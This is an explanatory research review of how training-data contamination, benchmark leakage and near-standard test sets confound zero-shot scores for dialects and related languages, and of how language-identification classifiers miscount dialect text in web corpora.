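# Data contamination and scarce test data in measuring the multilingual abilities of language models

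## What a zero-shot score in a related language is meant to show

Zero-shot cross-lingual generalisation is a language model's ability to do a task in a language it was not trained on, by drawing on languages it did learn. Researchers often test for it in closely related languages. They take a model that handles Hindi, German or Arabic well, give it the same task in Bhojpuri, Swiss German or Tunisian Arabic, and treat the score as a measure of how much ability carries over. This interpretation is valid only if the model was trained on no text in the smaller language and the test measures ability in that language, and researchers can seldom be sure of either.

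### Models, tokens and related languages

A language model is a statistical program that predicts missing or upcoming pieces of text. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to improve its predictions on a pretraining corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from the web. They usually then tune it on a smaller collection of tasks and answers. Text in the tested language can enter at either stage.

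Language models read text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word or an unfamiliar spelling is split into several. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) shows this with the German words *Regnet es heute* ("is it raining today"). The open model Llama 2 splits them into *Reg*, *net*, *es* and *heute*. The South Tyrolean version becomes *Reg*, *nt*, *S*, *he* and *inte*, so "today" is no longer one token, and the model has to work from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. In the paper's Italian data, dialect text took 2.14 tokens per word, against 1.82 for the standard language. The difference was much smaller in Arabic (5.46 against 5.43), because Llama 2 already splits Arabic almost into single letters.

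A high-resource language has abundant digital text, as Hindi, German and Spanish do. A related language here means a smaller language or dialect close to a high-resource one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) put the number of written languages at about 3,800 and observed that even the multilingual models of the time covered only about 100 of them. Many of the rest are close to a high-resource language, which is why transfer from that language is so attractive.

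### What "zero-shot" claims

"Zero-shot" has been used more and less strictly over the years. In the older usage, which *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) records, a model tuned for a task in English performs zero-shot transfer if it then does the task in another language without labelled examples in that language. Its pretraining corpus may contain any amount of ordinary text in that language. In prompting, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples, regardless of which languages the model learned.

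Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, proposed a strict definition of zero-shot, in which the language variety of the test appears in no stage of training. Testing a standard Italian model on Neapolitan meets this definition, but testing a multilingual model on Spanish does not if its developers deliberately trained it on Spanish. They conceded that the web text used to train an Italian model may contain some Neapolitan by accident, and they did not control for it, so the definition as they applied it rules out only intentional training on the test variety. Their 2026 study has the same gap, since it treats any dialect text in its training corpus as incidental.

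The literature uses "contamination" for both exposure and leakage, although they have opposite consequences for a speaker of the dialect. Exposure means that the training data contains text in the tested language, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Leakage means that the training data contains test items or translations of them. With exposure, the model's ability is real and only the label "zero-shot" is wrong. Leakage makes the score itself false, because a model can reproduce a stored answer without understanding the question.

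In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that supposedly English corpora with less than 1% foreign text could still hold hundreds of millions of foreign tokens. The models generalised to other languages better than expected. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not regard the foreign text as a defect in the models, but given this exposure, they objected to calling the result zero-shot transfer.

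### The tests and their scores

Four kinds of test recur in this literature. In translation, the model usually turns a sentence of the related language into English. The standard source is FLORES-200, a parallel test set (one with the same items in many languages). In inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In reading comprehension, the model answers questions about a short passage. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, wrote 900 four-choice questions on FLORES-200 passages. In topic labelling, the model identifies what a sentence is about. Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIB-200*, labelled the English sentences of FLORES-200 and carried the labels over to the other languages, which gives 204 test sentences in each.

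Except in translation, the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of right answers, which means little without knowing what guessing would score. Guessing would score 33% on inference and 25% on Belebele. On SIB-200, which has seven topics, random guessing would score 14%, but always answering "science/technology" would score 25%, because a quarter of the test sentences carry that label. Classification scores can also depend on how the labels are worded. Bafna and colleagues found that inference scores were highly sensitive to changes in the three label words, and judged translation into English the steadier test of comprehension.

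Translation needs other measures. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. *chrF* (Popović, 2015) compares sequences of characters instead, so it gives credit for a word with the wrong ending. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural model on human judgements to rate a translation from its source and a reference.

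None of these metrics is reliable when the output is a dialect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) points out that overlap counts penalise legitimate variants when a dialect has no fixed spelling, and that neural metrics tuned on standard German may favour Swiss German that resembles it. *When Does Monolingual Data Help Multilingual Translation* (2023) notes that COMET's reliability for low-resource languages is unclear. Translating from a dialect into English avoids the spelling problem because the output and the reference are both in English.

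### Five readings of one score

In an invented example, a model answers 200 reading questions, each with four options. It gets 140 right (70%) in the standard language and 124 right (62%) on the same questions in dialect A. A gap of this size is ordinary. *DEPART* (2026) estimates that languages typically deviate from the average for a given model and test by about 8 to 9 accuracy points. Since guessing yields 25%, the model has lost 8 of the 45 points it had above chance, a performance drop of 18%. From the same 70%, losing eight points would be a drop of 22% on three-way inference and 40% on a two-way choice.

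The score is meant to show transfer, meaning that the model learned the standard language and can cope with A because enough of A's vocabulary and grammar is similar. If so, the score should depend on linguistic distance. A second dialect, B, that is as close to the standard as A should also score about 62%, even if nobody writes B online, and a more distant dialect should score less. Some kind of transfer does seem to occur without exposure. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports an audit of the corpora behind a set of models, each trained nominally on one language. In the nine languages of the main analysis, at most 0.1% of sampled lines were confidently identifiable as English. That is roughly 1 megabyte in the largest corpora, too little to explain the cross-lingual ability the study measured. Such an audit is weaker evidence for a dialect, because automatic language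 identification often confuses closely related varieties.

Dialect text in the training data would also produce the same 62%. The model's ability in B would then be genuine, but its score should depend on the amount of B text in the corpus, and an equally close dialect with little written presence should score below A. The amount need not be large. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) tested whether a sentence in one language made a model favour the same grammatical construction in another. A model already trained on Dutch showed the effect after fewer than a million tokens of English. Dutch and English are closely related, so the finding fits the dialect case, though it concerns shared grammar rather than task performance. The paper also suggests that stray English in the Dutch data may have caused some apparent effects before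 the English training began.

Now suppose the test had leaked, and the model's true ability in A is 50% but it has memorised the answers to 48 of the 200 questions. It gets those 48 right, plus half of the remaining 152, and the total is again 124. Its score would fall to about 50% on fresh questions in A, and also on an unpublished test in B if B is no harder than A. The score might stay high if the test in B were a translation of the leaked questions.

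Leakage of test items is hard to tell from exposure to the language, as results for the multilingual model BLOOMZ show. Bafna and colleagues tested it on translation into English with FLORES-200, and it scored 4 BLEU points higher from Galician than from Spanish, the high-resource neighbour from which its ability in Galician was supposed to come. They called this a "clear red flag" and named unreported Galician text and leaked test items as possible causes. Leakage is a serious possibility because Bandarkar and colleagues report that BLOOMZ's developers had tuned it for translation on FLORES data, though this doesn't establish whether that data included the Galician test sentences.

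The test may also be too close to the standard. If 120 of the 200 questions in A are nearly standard text, the model should get 70% of them right, or 84. If it gets only half of the 80 questions in real dialect right, that adds 40, for the same total of 124. The model could reach this score even if none of the test had leaked. The prediction for B depends on who wrote its test. The model could score as well as it did on A if B's test was adapted from the standard, but questions that B's speakers wrote themselves would pull the score towards 50%.

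Arabic is the clearest example. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced FLORES-200, reports that translators produced several of the dataset's Arabic dialect versions by adapting the Modern Standard Arabic text. In the Najdi version, from central Arabia, on average 3% of the tokens in a sentence are missing from the standard sentence, compared with 32% in the Tunisian version. On a variant of BLEU that counts word fragments, translation into English scored 46.8 from Najdi, 38.6 from Tunisian and 48.3 from the standard. *No Language Left Behind* attributes the strong Najdi result to transfer from the standard, but the Najdi text is so similar to the standard text that the model was largely translating the standard itself.

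Some of that closeness may be genuine. Arabic speakers use more standard forms in formal registers, and FLORES-200 consists of encyclopedic and news text. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a set of exam-style questions translated by hand into five dialects by native or near-native speakers, also found Saudi the closest of the five to the standard. A high Najdi score can therefore be fair for formal writing but a poor guide to performance on chat messages. Scores also depend on how the text was produced, as well as on its vocabulary. In the South Levantine version, which translators made directly from English, 42% of tokens do not appear in the corresponding standard sentence, yet it scored 48.2, level with the standard. *No Language Left Behind* suggests that text translated directly from English may stay closer to English in meaning and syntax.

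These versions remain in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, includes Najdi among its translation results, and *Jais 3* (2026) still takes eight Arabic dialects from the successor set, FLORES+. Srivastava and Chiang's 2026 study handled the problem better. It also reported its topic-labelling average without the Najdi, Mesopotamian and Ta'izzi-Adeni versions, because Laurie Burchell, a researcher at Common Crawl, had flagged their overlap with the standard. Excluding them lowered the average by one to two points.

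Finally, the score of 124 right answers comes from a small sample of 200 questions. Another 200 questions of the same kind could easily give anything from 55% to 69%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the eight-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so the dialect might not lower the model's score. A model that either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options would also owe about 25 of its 124 right answers to guessing. Because of chance, a repeat of the test in A may give a different score, but this gives no basis for predicting the result in B.

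This difficulty arises in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), which compares two varieties of Egyptian Arabic. Accuracy was usually higher in the more prestigious variety, but often only slightly, and in one case it was lower. The best accuracy was only around 66%, so many of the wrong answers may be due to hard questions rather than dialect.

More than one of the five readings can also be true at once. The most informative B would be a dialect as close to the standard as A, almost absent from the web, with a large unpublished test that its own speakers wrote. A score near 62% on that test would favour transfer. A much lower score would count against transfer, but would not show which of the other causes had raised the score in A.

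### Why the cause of the score matters

Such a dialect is hard to find, for two reasons that Bafna and colleagues treat as confounds in the study of cross-lingual generalisation: training data contains "unknown quantities" of related-language traces, and the related languages themselves often lack evaluation data. They add that researchers have no guarantee that either a language (exposure) or its task data (leakage) is absent from training. The two confounds make each other worse. When test data is scarce, researchers turn to the few public test sets, which are the most likely to have leaked, and to dialects with enough written text to support a test, which the model is also more likely to have seen in training. Bafna and colleagues responded by generating artificial relatives of real languages.

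What a developer can conclude about varieties that have no test depends on what caused the score. If the 62% comes from transfer, the developer can estimate performance in an untested dialect from its distance to the standard, a use Bafna and colleagues propose for their method. If it comes from dialect text in the training data, the developer needs to know how much text the untested dialect has, and most varieties will have very little. If it comes from leakage or a near-standard test, the score is no reason to trust the model even in dialect A.

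*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) asked open models, including Llama 3.3 and several versions of Qwen, to define words from the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. On average, 4.24% of their definitions were correct, and the best model reached 6.27%. The same models averaged 86.89% when defining English words in English. Isolated dialect words are harder than running text, where context and shared vocabulary help, and these were not the strongest models of 2026. Even so, a developer who had seen only the English result would have had no warning that the models would do so badly on the dialect.

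## Counting the related-language text in the training data

Since dialect text in the training data can produce the same score as transfer, an evaluator needs to know how much of it there was. If the corpus is downloadable, the evaluator can run a language identification program, which labels text by language, and add up everything labelled as the dialect. This works well for widely used languages, but for a rare dialect it can overestimate the amount of text a hundredfold or miss most of it.

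### Labelling text by language

Most classifiers for web corpora follow fastText, a design simple enough to run on billions of pages. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program breaks each word into short overlapping strings of characters, so that *heute* yields *heu*, *eut* and *ute*. Each string and each whole word has a vector, a list of numbers learned from labelled text. The program averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into one score per language. The scores add up to 1, and the language with the highest score becomes the label. Averaging discards word order, so two varieties that share most of their spellings produce almost the same average. GlotLID, a classifier of this type, covers about 2,000 languages, and OpenLID, an alternative, covers about 200.

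An auditor can label whole documents or single lines or sentences. A document label gives only the main language and misses any others in the document. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train BLOOM, the open model from which BLOOMZ was made. The corpus's compilers set out to collect text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. For *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), researchers ran the classifier cld3 over every sentence in a random 1% of the documents, 51 million in all. They found Japanese (0.54%), Italian (0.28%), German (0.21%), Russian (0.03%), Thai (0.006%) and Burmese (0.00003%), none of which the compilers had meant to include. Mixed-language writing and comments in computer code may account for some of this text.

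Other researchers relied on the list of intended languages. *BLOOM+1* (2022) treats German, Bulgarian, Russian, Greek, Turkish and Thai as languages BLOOM had never seen, but all six appeared in the sentence count. *Understanding BLOOM* (2022) calls a German test "completely zero-shot" on the grounds that the corpus contained no German. If the shares in the sample hold for tokens, BLOOM's training data of about 350 billion tokens included roughly 735 million tokens of German, 21 million of Thai and 100,000 of Burmese. A Dutch model learned English constructions from fewer than a million tokens, so German was hardly unseen for BLOOM, though Burmese may have been nearly so.

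These shares contain errors. Some of the 0.12% counted as Haitian Creole may be mislabelled French. Because cld3 has labels for only 107 languages and none for Swiss German, it would have counted any Swiss German in ROOTS as another language, most likely German.

The auditor also needs a confidence threshold. Corpus builders usually discard text whose top score is too low, often using a single threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 for every language. A single threshold penalises dialects, because the classifier divides its confidence between the dialect and a larger, closely related language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a web corpus with labels for more than a thousand languages, sets each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median confidence, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. In tests, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best near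 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili. Penedo and colleagues judged a threshold by the performance of models trained on the remaining text, which is sensible for building a corpus. An auditor, however, also wants to count text that makes poor training data, and so should report the count at several thresholds.

### Why most hits for a rare variety are false

Three quantities determine how far to trust a count. Prevalence, *x*, is the share of documents that really are in the variety. Recall, *r*, is the share of those documents that the classifier labels correctly. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of all other documents that it wrongly labels as the variety. In a corpus of *N* documents, the classifier makes *Nxr* correct hits and *N*(1 − *x*)*f* false ones. Precision is the correct share of all hits, and *N* cancels out:

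precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, 10,000 of them in the dialect, and the classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 9,000 of the dialect documents but also mislabels 0.1% of the rest, about a million. Precision is 0.9%, and the auditor's count is about a hundred times too high.

On a benchmark of 1,000 dialect documents and 1,000 others, the same classifier would correctly flag 900 documents and wrongly flag one, a precision of 99.9%. To reach even 50% precision in the large corpus, it would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million.

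Caswell, Breiner and colleagues published this formula in *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) after running into the problem at Google. They used a classifier for 224 languages in a crawl of about 100 billion documents. On clean test data, the classifier's median F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 96.8%. For a sample of languages, they then showed 100 to 1,000 of the crawled sentences per language to people who spoke the language or a close relative of it. The median share of sentences in the right language was about 5%. The share was 4% for Bhojpuri and 2% for Swiss German. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a median F1 of 98% on benchmarks and 5% precision on the web. The 98% belongs to sister models of the one used in the crawl, but the gap is about as large at 96.8%.

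Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo. For dialects, the main source of false hits is a closely related language with far more text. FineWeb2 contains 22 million Hindi documents, and a classifier that mistook just 1% of them for Bhojpuri would add 220,000 false documents to the Bhojpuri count. An overall false positive rate can hide this problem because it averages over many languages that are easy to distinguish from Bhojpuri. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate against the major languages of the web.

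Word lists can remove some of the errors. One of their filters keeps a sentence only if it contains a word that is common in the target language and rare on the rest of the web, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin. This raised precision from 5% to 80% for Oromo, but left it at 4% for Bhojpuri and 2% for Swiss German. A larger neural classifier, trained partly on the noisy crawl, reached 83% precision for Bhojpuri but only 16% for Swiss German. Penedo and colleagues used similar lists to check FineWeb2. In about a third of the roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's characteristic words. When a small language was related to a large one, false positives sometimes made up over 90% of the small language's data before filtering.

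An auditor can also skip the labels and count characteristic words directly. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video generators on prompts containing English dialect words, such as "brinjal", Indian English for an eggplant. It reports a correlation between how often the words appeared in training data and how much performance fell. The method isn't specific to images, but it needs words with a stable spelling and no other common meaning. For example, "whip" is African American English for a car, but a count of "whip" would mostly find uses with other meanings.

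An auditor can correct the count by manually checking a sample of the documents labelled as dialect. The estimated number of dialect documents is the number labelled as dialect, multiplied by the precision found in the sample and divided by the classifier's recall. In the worked example this recovers the true 10,000, but only with a large sample. Among 100 labelled documents, the auditor would usually find one real dialect document or none. A sample of 1,000 would contain about nine, and with so few, the margin of error on the total would run from about 5,000 to 19,000. Recall on web text is harder to measure than precision, because the dialect documents the classifier missed are scattered through the rest of the corpus.

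### Dialect text counted as something else

A language classifier cannot identify a variety it has no label for. OpenLID-v2 recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also write a great deal in Latin script. It was used to label HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus. When people inspected the corpus, they found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script. The error doubled the count for Bosnian and left a large amount of Serbian text out of the count for Serbian.

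Adding the missing label helped only partly. Fedorova and colleagues gave OpenLID-v3 a label for Latin-script Serbian and tested it on the posts of 94 Serbian Twitter users. Every user it labelled as Serbian was Serbian, but it identified only 31% of the Serbian users. On parliamentary speeches its recall was 54%. GlotLID's recall was 24% on the Twitter posts and 32% on the speeches. Recall above 90% on clean, edited text therefore does not reliably predict recall on the informal writing in which dialects mostly appear.

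Classifiers also need a label for text that is not in any human language, such as computer code and badly encoded pages. Without one, they assign such text to whichever language it resembles. Fedorova and colleagues call this the "trash bin" phenomenon. In HPLT 3.0, the language that collected this text was Ligurian, a Romance language of north-western Italy. OpenLID-v3 has a "not-a-language" class for such text, but in the parliamentary test it often put colloquial speech with loose syntax and little punctuation there too. Much dialect writing has the same features, so an audit of dialect text should include that class.

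Ligurian had another source of false hits. In a set of translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, OpenLID-v2 labelled 31% of the Occitan samples as Ligurian. On inspection, four of the seven translations marked as Occitan turned out to be in Francoprovençal, a related language that the classifier did not cover.

OpenLID-v2 often confused Arabic dialects on its test sets, so Fedorova and colleagues merged eight of them into a single Arabic label. The tests probably caused part of the confusion, because some of the FLORES Arabic versions differ little from Standard Arabic. The merger makes the labels more reliable, but an auditor can't use them to find out how much Tunisian or Egyptian Arabic a corpus contains.

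Requiring two classifiers to agree also reduces coverage. Fedorova and colleagues combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID and kept a label only when both assigned it. On Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, this raised precision to 98.5%, from 96.5% and 97.6% for the two classifiers alone. However, average recall fell from about 75% to 69%, and the combination discarded 45% of the Venetian samples. On the Twitter data the two classifiers never agreed, so the combination found no Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian users. HPLT 4.0, the next version of the corpus, uses this method, so an auditor who relies on its Venetian count will probably underestimate how much Venetian is on the web.

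Some sentences are valid in more than one language, so they have no single right label. For *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected sentences made entirely of words common in both of two neighbouring languages, and asked native speakers or advanced students which ones were valid in each. One sentence that Czech and Slovak share is *Je to obrovský problém*, which means "It is a huge problem". They then gave the sentences valid in both languages to four classifiers, each of which had to choose one label.

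The classifiers usually labelled the sentences as the larger language. GlotLID labelled 97% of the Portuguese-Galician sentences as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech-Slovak sentences as Czech, and GlotLID 83%, although an older fastText model labelled 62% of them as Slovak. The choice of classifier can change a count greatly, as the Galician share of the same 1,143 sentences ranged from 2% to 47%. The sentences average only six to eight words, and a whole document offers more clues. All four pairs are European languages with established spelling, so the results may not apply to dialects without it.

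Shared sentences also make it hard to define exposure to a language. A model trained on the sentence *Je to obrovský problém* from a Czech website has also been trained on a correct Slovak sentence. If that counts as exposure to Slovak, then every corpus with plenty of Czech contains Slovak, and zero-shot transfer between the two is impossible by definition. It makes more sense to count only text that is distinctively in the smaller variety, and to treat shared sentences as part of the similarity that makes transfer work.

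### How accurate classifiers are on web text

Correcting for these errors requires knowing a classifier's error rates on the kind of text it will label. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this purpose. It combines pages from two crawls by Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive underlies most open web corpora, with text from an existing multilingual corpus. More than eighty annotators, mostly researchers working on their own languages, marked which lines were in which language. The test has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have more than 100 lines each.

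The table shows each classifier's average F1 over the languages it covers, first on the clean translated sentences of FLORES+ and then on CommonLID. The last column shows the false positive rate on all the test sets combined, for 76 languages that seven of the classifiers all cover.

| Classifier | F1 on FLORES+ | F1 on CommonLID | CommonLID languages covered | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
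| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 0.2% |
| fastText (from *No Language Left Behind*) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 0.5% |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 0.1% |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 0.5% |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 1.4% |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 0.4% |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 0.2% |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | not tested |

Every classifier does worse on web text than on FLORES+, and GlotLID, the best on FLORES+, loses 28 points. The two tests contain different languages, so not all of the loss is due to the type of text. CLD2 scores highest on CommonLID but leaves out most small languages, so its score does not make it the best choice for a dialect audit.

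The false positive rate of 0.1% in the worked example is thus the best in this table. GlotLID has a lower rate, 0.006%, averaged over 1,351 languages. At that rate, the example would still yield about 60,000 false hits and 9,000 correct ones, a precision of 13%.

CommonLID probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy. Finding languages such as Ligurian by reading random web pages would take too long, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three existing classifiers, including GlotLID and OpenLID, to choose most of the pages. Dialect text that none of the three recognises had little chance of entering the test. Annotators also disagreed about some labels. Of the 2,043 lines given two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian.

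Classifiers can also have seen their own test data. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AFROSCOPE*, checked for this in African languages. They counted a test sentence as overlapping if every four-word or four-token sequence in it occurred within a single training sentence. By this measure, GlotLID's training collection overlapped with 14% of the sentences in MCS-350, a set of stories, 8% in MAFAND, a news set, 7% in the African part of CommonLID, and none in FLORES+. GlotLID and ConLID were both trained on that collection. They beat Kwon and colleagues' own classifiers on only two of seven test sets, MCS-350 and MAFAND, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that the overlap contributed. If overlap inflates a classifier's measured recall, an auditor who uses that figure to correct a count will correct it too little.

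Even without labelled data, an auditor can measure how much a count depends on the classifier. Foroutan and colleagues ran ConLID on FineWeb2 documents that GlotLID had already labelled. The two classifiers agreed on about 90% of documents in 1,396 languages with plenty of training text. In 273 languages with little training text, they agreed on only 59%, so switching classifiers would relabel about four documents in ten. The classifiers may also share errors that comparing them cannot reveal, because both learned from the same collection, which for many languages contains only a Bible translation.

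Large language models have so far been no better than GlotLID at identifying languages. On a sample of the combined tests, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored almost as high as GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). On the 640 languages of Kwon and colleagues' own test set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4, GPT-5.4-mini 45.3 and GlotLID 69.1. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, but at present those models would be too expensive to use for labelling billions of documents.

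### Published counts, and corpora that nobody can inspect

FineWeb2 has the most detailed public counts. Its tables list 62 million documents in Standard Arabic, 2,365,405 in Moroccan Arabic (844 million words) and 853,290 in Egyptian Arabic (345 million words). Even if the language classifier had mislabelled nine in ten of the Moroccan documents, more than 80 million words of Moroccan Arabic would remain. That is enough to conclude that a model trained on such data has seen some Moroccan Arabic. But the counts are too rough to show that the web has more text in Moroccan Arabic than in Egyptian Arabic, which has far more speakers, because classifier errors could explain the difference.

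Other entries in the same tables are hard to believe. FineWeb2 has 21.2 million documents in Bosnian and 6.2 million in Croatian, though Croatian has more speakers. The likely reason is that the two languages were confused with each other and with Serbian. FineWeb2 also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German that died out around 1500. These words come from only 84,495 documents, which average about 6,000 words each, compared with about 530 for German documents. Checking for such anomalies takes minutes and identifies labels whose documents need to be sampled manually before anyone uses the counts.

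Most developers of leading models do not release their training data, so auditors must rely on indirect evidence. A model card, the developer's published description of a model, often lists the languages that the model supports. If the tested variety is on the list, the auditor can assume exposure. If it is not, the model may still have been trained on it. The list of intended languages for ROOTS was public and precise, but it did not include German, which was present in the data. When a list names only "Arabic" or "German", it is also unclear whether the developer meant to include the dialects.

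When a developer's corpus is closed, an auditor can use counts from FineWeb2 as a partial substitute, assuming that the developer drew on the same public web. This works best for comparing varieties. A variety with a million genuine documents in FineWeb2 very probably had more text in the closed corpus than one with fifty. The counts are much less reliable for estimating absolute amounts, because FineWeb2 stops in April 2024 and so lacks more than two years of web text that a model released in late 2026 may have been trained on. It also contains no private messages, licensed books or text written to order for training.

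The way the corpus was built also leaves out some text. Penedo and colleagues started with the roughly 60% of documents that an earlier filter had not identified as English, so dialect passages on mainly English pages were not counted. They also kept only one copy from each group of near-identical pages, although a developer may have trained on many. An auditor who finds little dialect text in the finished corpus should also search the version they released from before the final filters.

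The sources of the text matter as well as its quantity. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. For these varieties, a proxy count is a poor measure of how much everyday speech a model has seen. Public web crawls also reach least into private chats and social media, where people write dialect most freely, so a closed model may have seen a variety even if its count in FineWeb2 is near zero.

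## Testing whether that text explains the score

A count of dialect text shows that a model could have learned the dialect directly, but not how much of its score would remain without that text. Early work looked for a correlation between more training text in a language and better scores in it. Later work removed some of the text and retrained the models.

### Scores that follow the amount of text

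Blevins and Zettlemoyer studied BERT, RoBERTa and T5, the standard English models of the time. They ran the fastText language classifier on each line of six corpora used to train these models, and counted a line as foreign if the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they classified only the first 50 million documents and extrapolated. The estimates ranged from about 300,000 foreign tokens in BookCorpus to 406 million in C4, a web crawl that its compilers had already filtered for English. RoBERTa's training data contained about 222 million, including 40 million in Spanish and 38 million in German. These counts include some mislabelled English, which made up about a quarter of the lines they checked by hand in one corpus.

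Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models in some 50 languages. In one test, the model predicted hidden words in Wikipedia text. Another test used part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For tagging, they left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal states, using labelled sentences in each language. The test therefore measures whether the model represents the grammar of, say, Dutch, but it isn't a zero-shot task. The English models did worse on average than multilingual ones, though T5 beat multilingual BERT in German and Portuguese. When they trained the whole model on the tagging data, RoBERTa averaged only 2.65 points below its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R.

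The table gives rank correlations across languages for the smaller version of each model. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The signs are set so that a positive number means better performance with more text, or with greater grammatical similarity to English.

| Model and test | Amount of text in the language | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
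| RoBERTa, hidden words | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, tagging, model unchanged | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, tagging, model adjusted | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| BERT, hidden words | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| BERT, tagging, model unchanged | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERT, tagging, model adjusted | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| T5, tagging, model unchanged | 0.13 | 0.27 |

RoBERTa's scores followed the amount of text about twice as closely as they followed similarity to English. BERT's tagging scores followed both about equally, and T5's scores followed similarity more closely. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attributed the weaker correlations with the amount of text to the tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. BERT's and T5's tokenisers replace any character they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token. BERT's did this to 60% of Korean tokens, and T5's to more than 40% of tokens in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian.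 A model that receives mostly unknown tokens can learn little from the text, however much there is. RoBERTa's tokeniser builds tokens from bytes, so it never produces unknown tokens. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer controlled for languages in non-Latin scripts, T5's correlation with the amount of text rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

Four close relatives of English show the pattern. RoBERTa's data held an estimated 37.8 million tokens of German, 4.8 million of Dutch, 594,000 of Afrikaans and 3,400 of Frisian. With the model unchanged, its tagging accuracy was 91.3% in German, 90.1% in Dutch, 88.9% in Afrikaans and 78.8% in Frisian. Frisian is among the languages closest to English, yet RoBERTa did worse there than a baseline that ignores context and gives each word its usual tag (85.2%). This would be expected if exposure mattered more than similarity, but four languages are weak evidence, and the labelled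 training sets also differed in size. BERT, whose data held 29,000 tokens of Dutch and 80 of Frisian, scored about 79% or 80% in both.

None of this shows that the foreign text caused the scores. The languages with the most text in an English crawl tend to be European, use Latin script and share much of their vocabulary with English, and any of these traits could help a model. Correlating scores with each trait separately cannot show which one is responsible. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggested retraining the models on verified English text to see how much performance they lose. They did not attempt this, and considered it nearly impossible to control the language of a corpus that large. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports that accuracy in judging word meanings correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining text in the tested language, and less consistently with syntactic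 similarity, but it also compares models that were already trained.

### Removing translations from PaLM's data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, came closer to the missing experiment. They studied PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). PaLM could translate even though nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do so from bilingual documents, which contain text in two languages.

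To find them, they cut the training data into instances, each a document or a piece of one up to 2,048 tokens long. They used a program to tag every token with a language, and counted an instance as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of English and another in a different language. By this definition, 1.4% of instances were bilingual. They then split each bilingual instance into sentences, converted every sentence into a vector with a model that places translations close together, and matched each sentence in the less frequent language to its nearest neighbour in the other. They counted pairs as translations if they were close enough and passed some quality filters. At least one such pair appeared in 0.34% of instances, and PaLM was trained on over 30 million pairs across 44 languages. The pairs were good enough to train a conventional French-to-English system, which scored 37.3 BLEU after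 training on 3.3 million of them, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation corpus.

The count makes the 2022 result harder to interpret. Across the 44 languages, the number of instances written only in a given language correlated at 0.94 with the number containing translations. If a model does better in languages with more text, the cause might be either the ordinary text or the accompanying translations.

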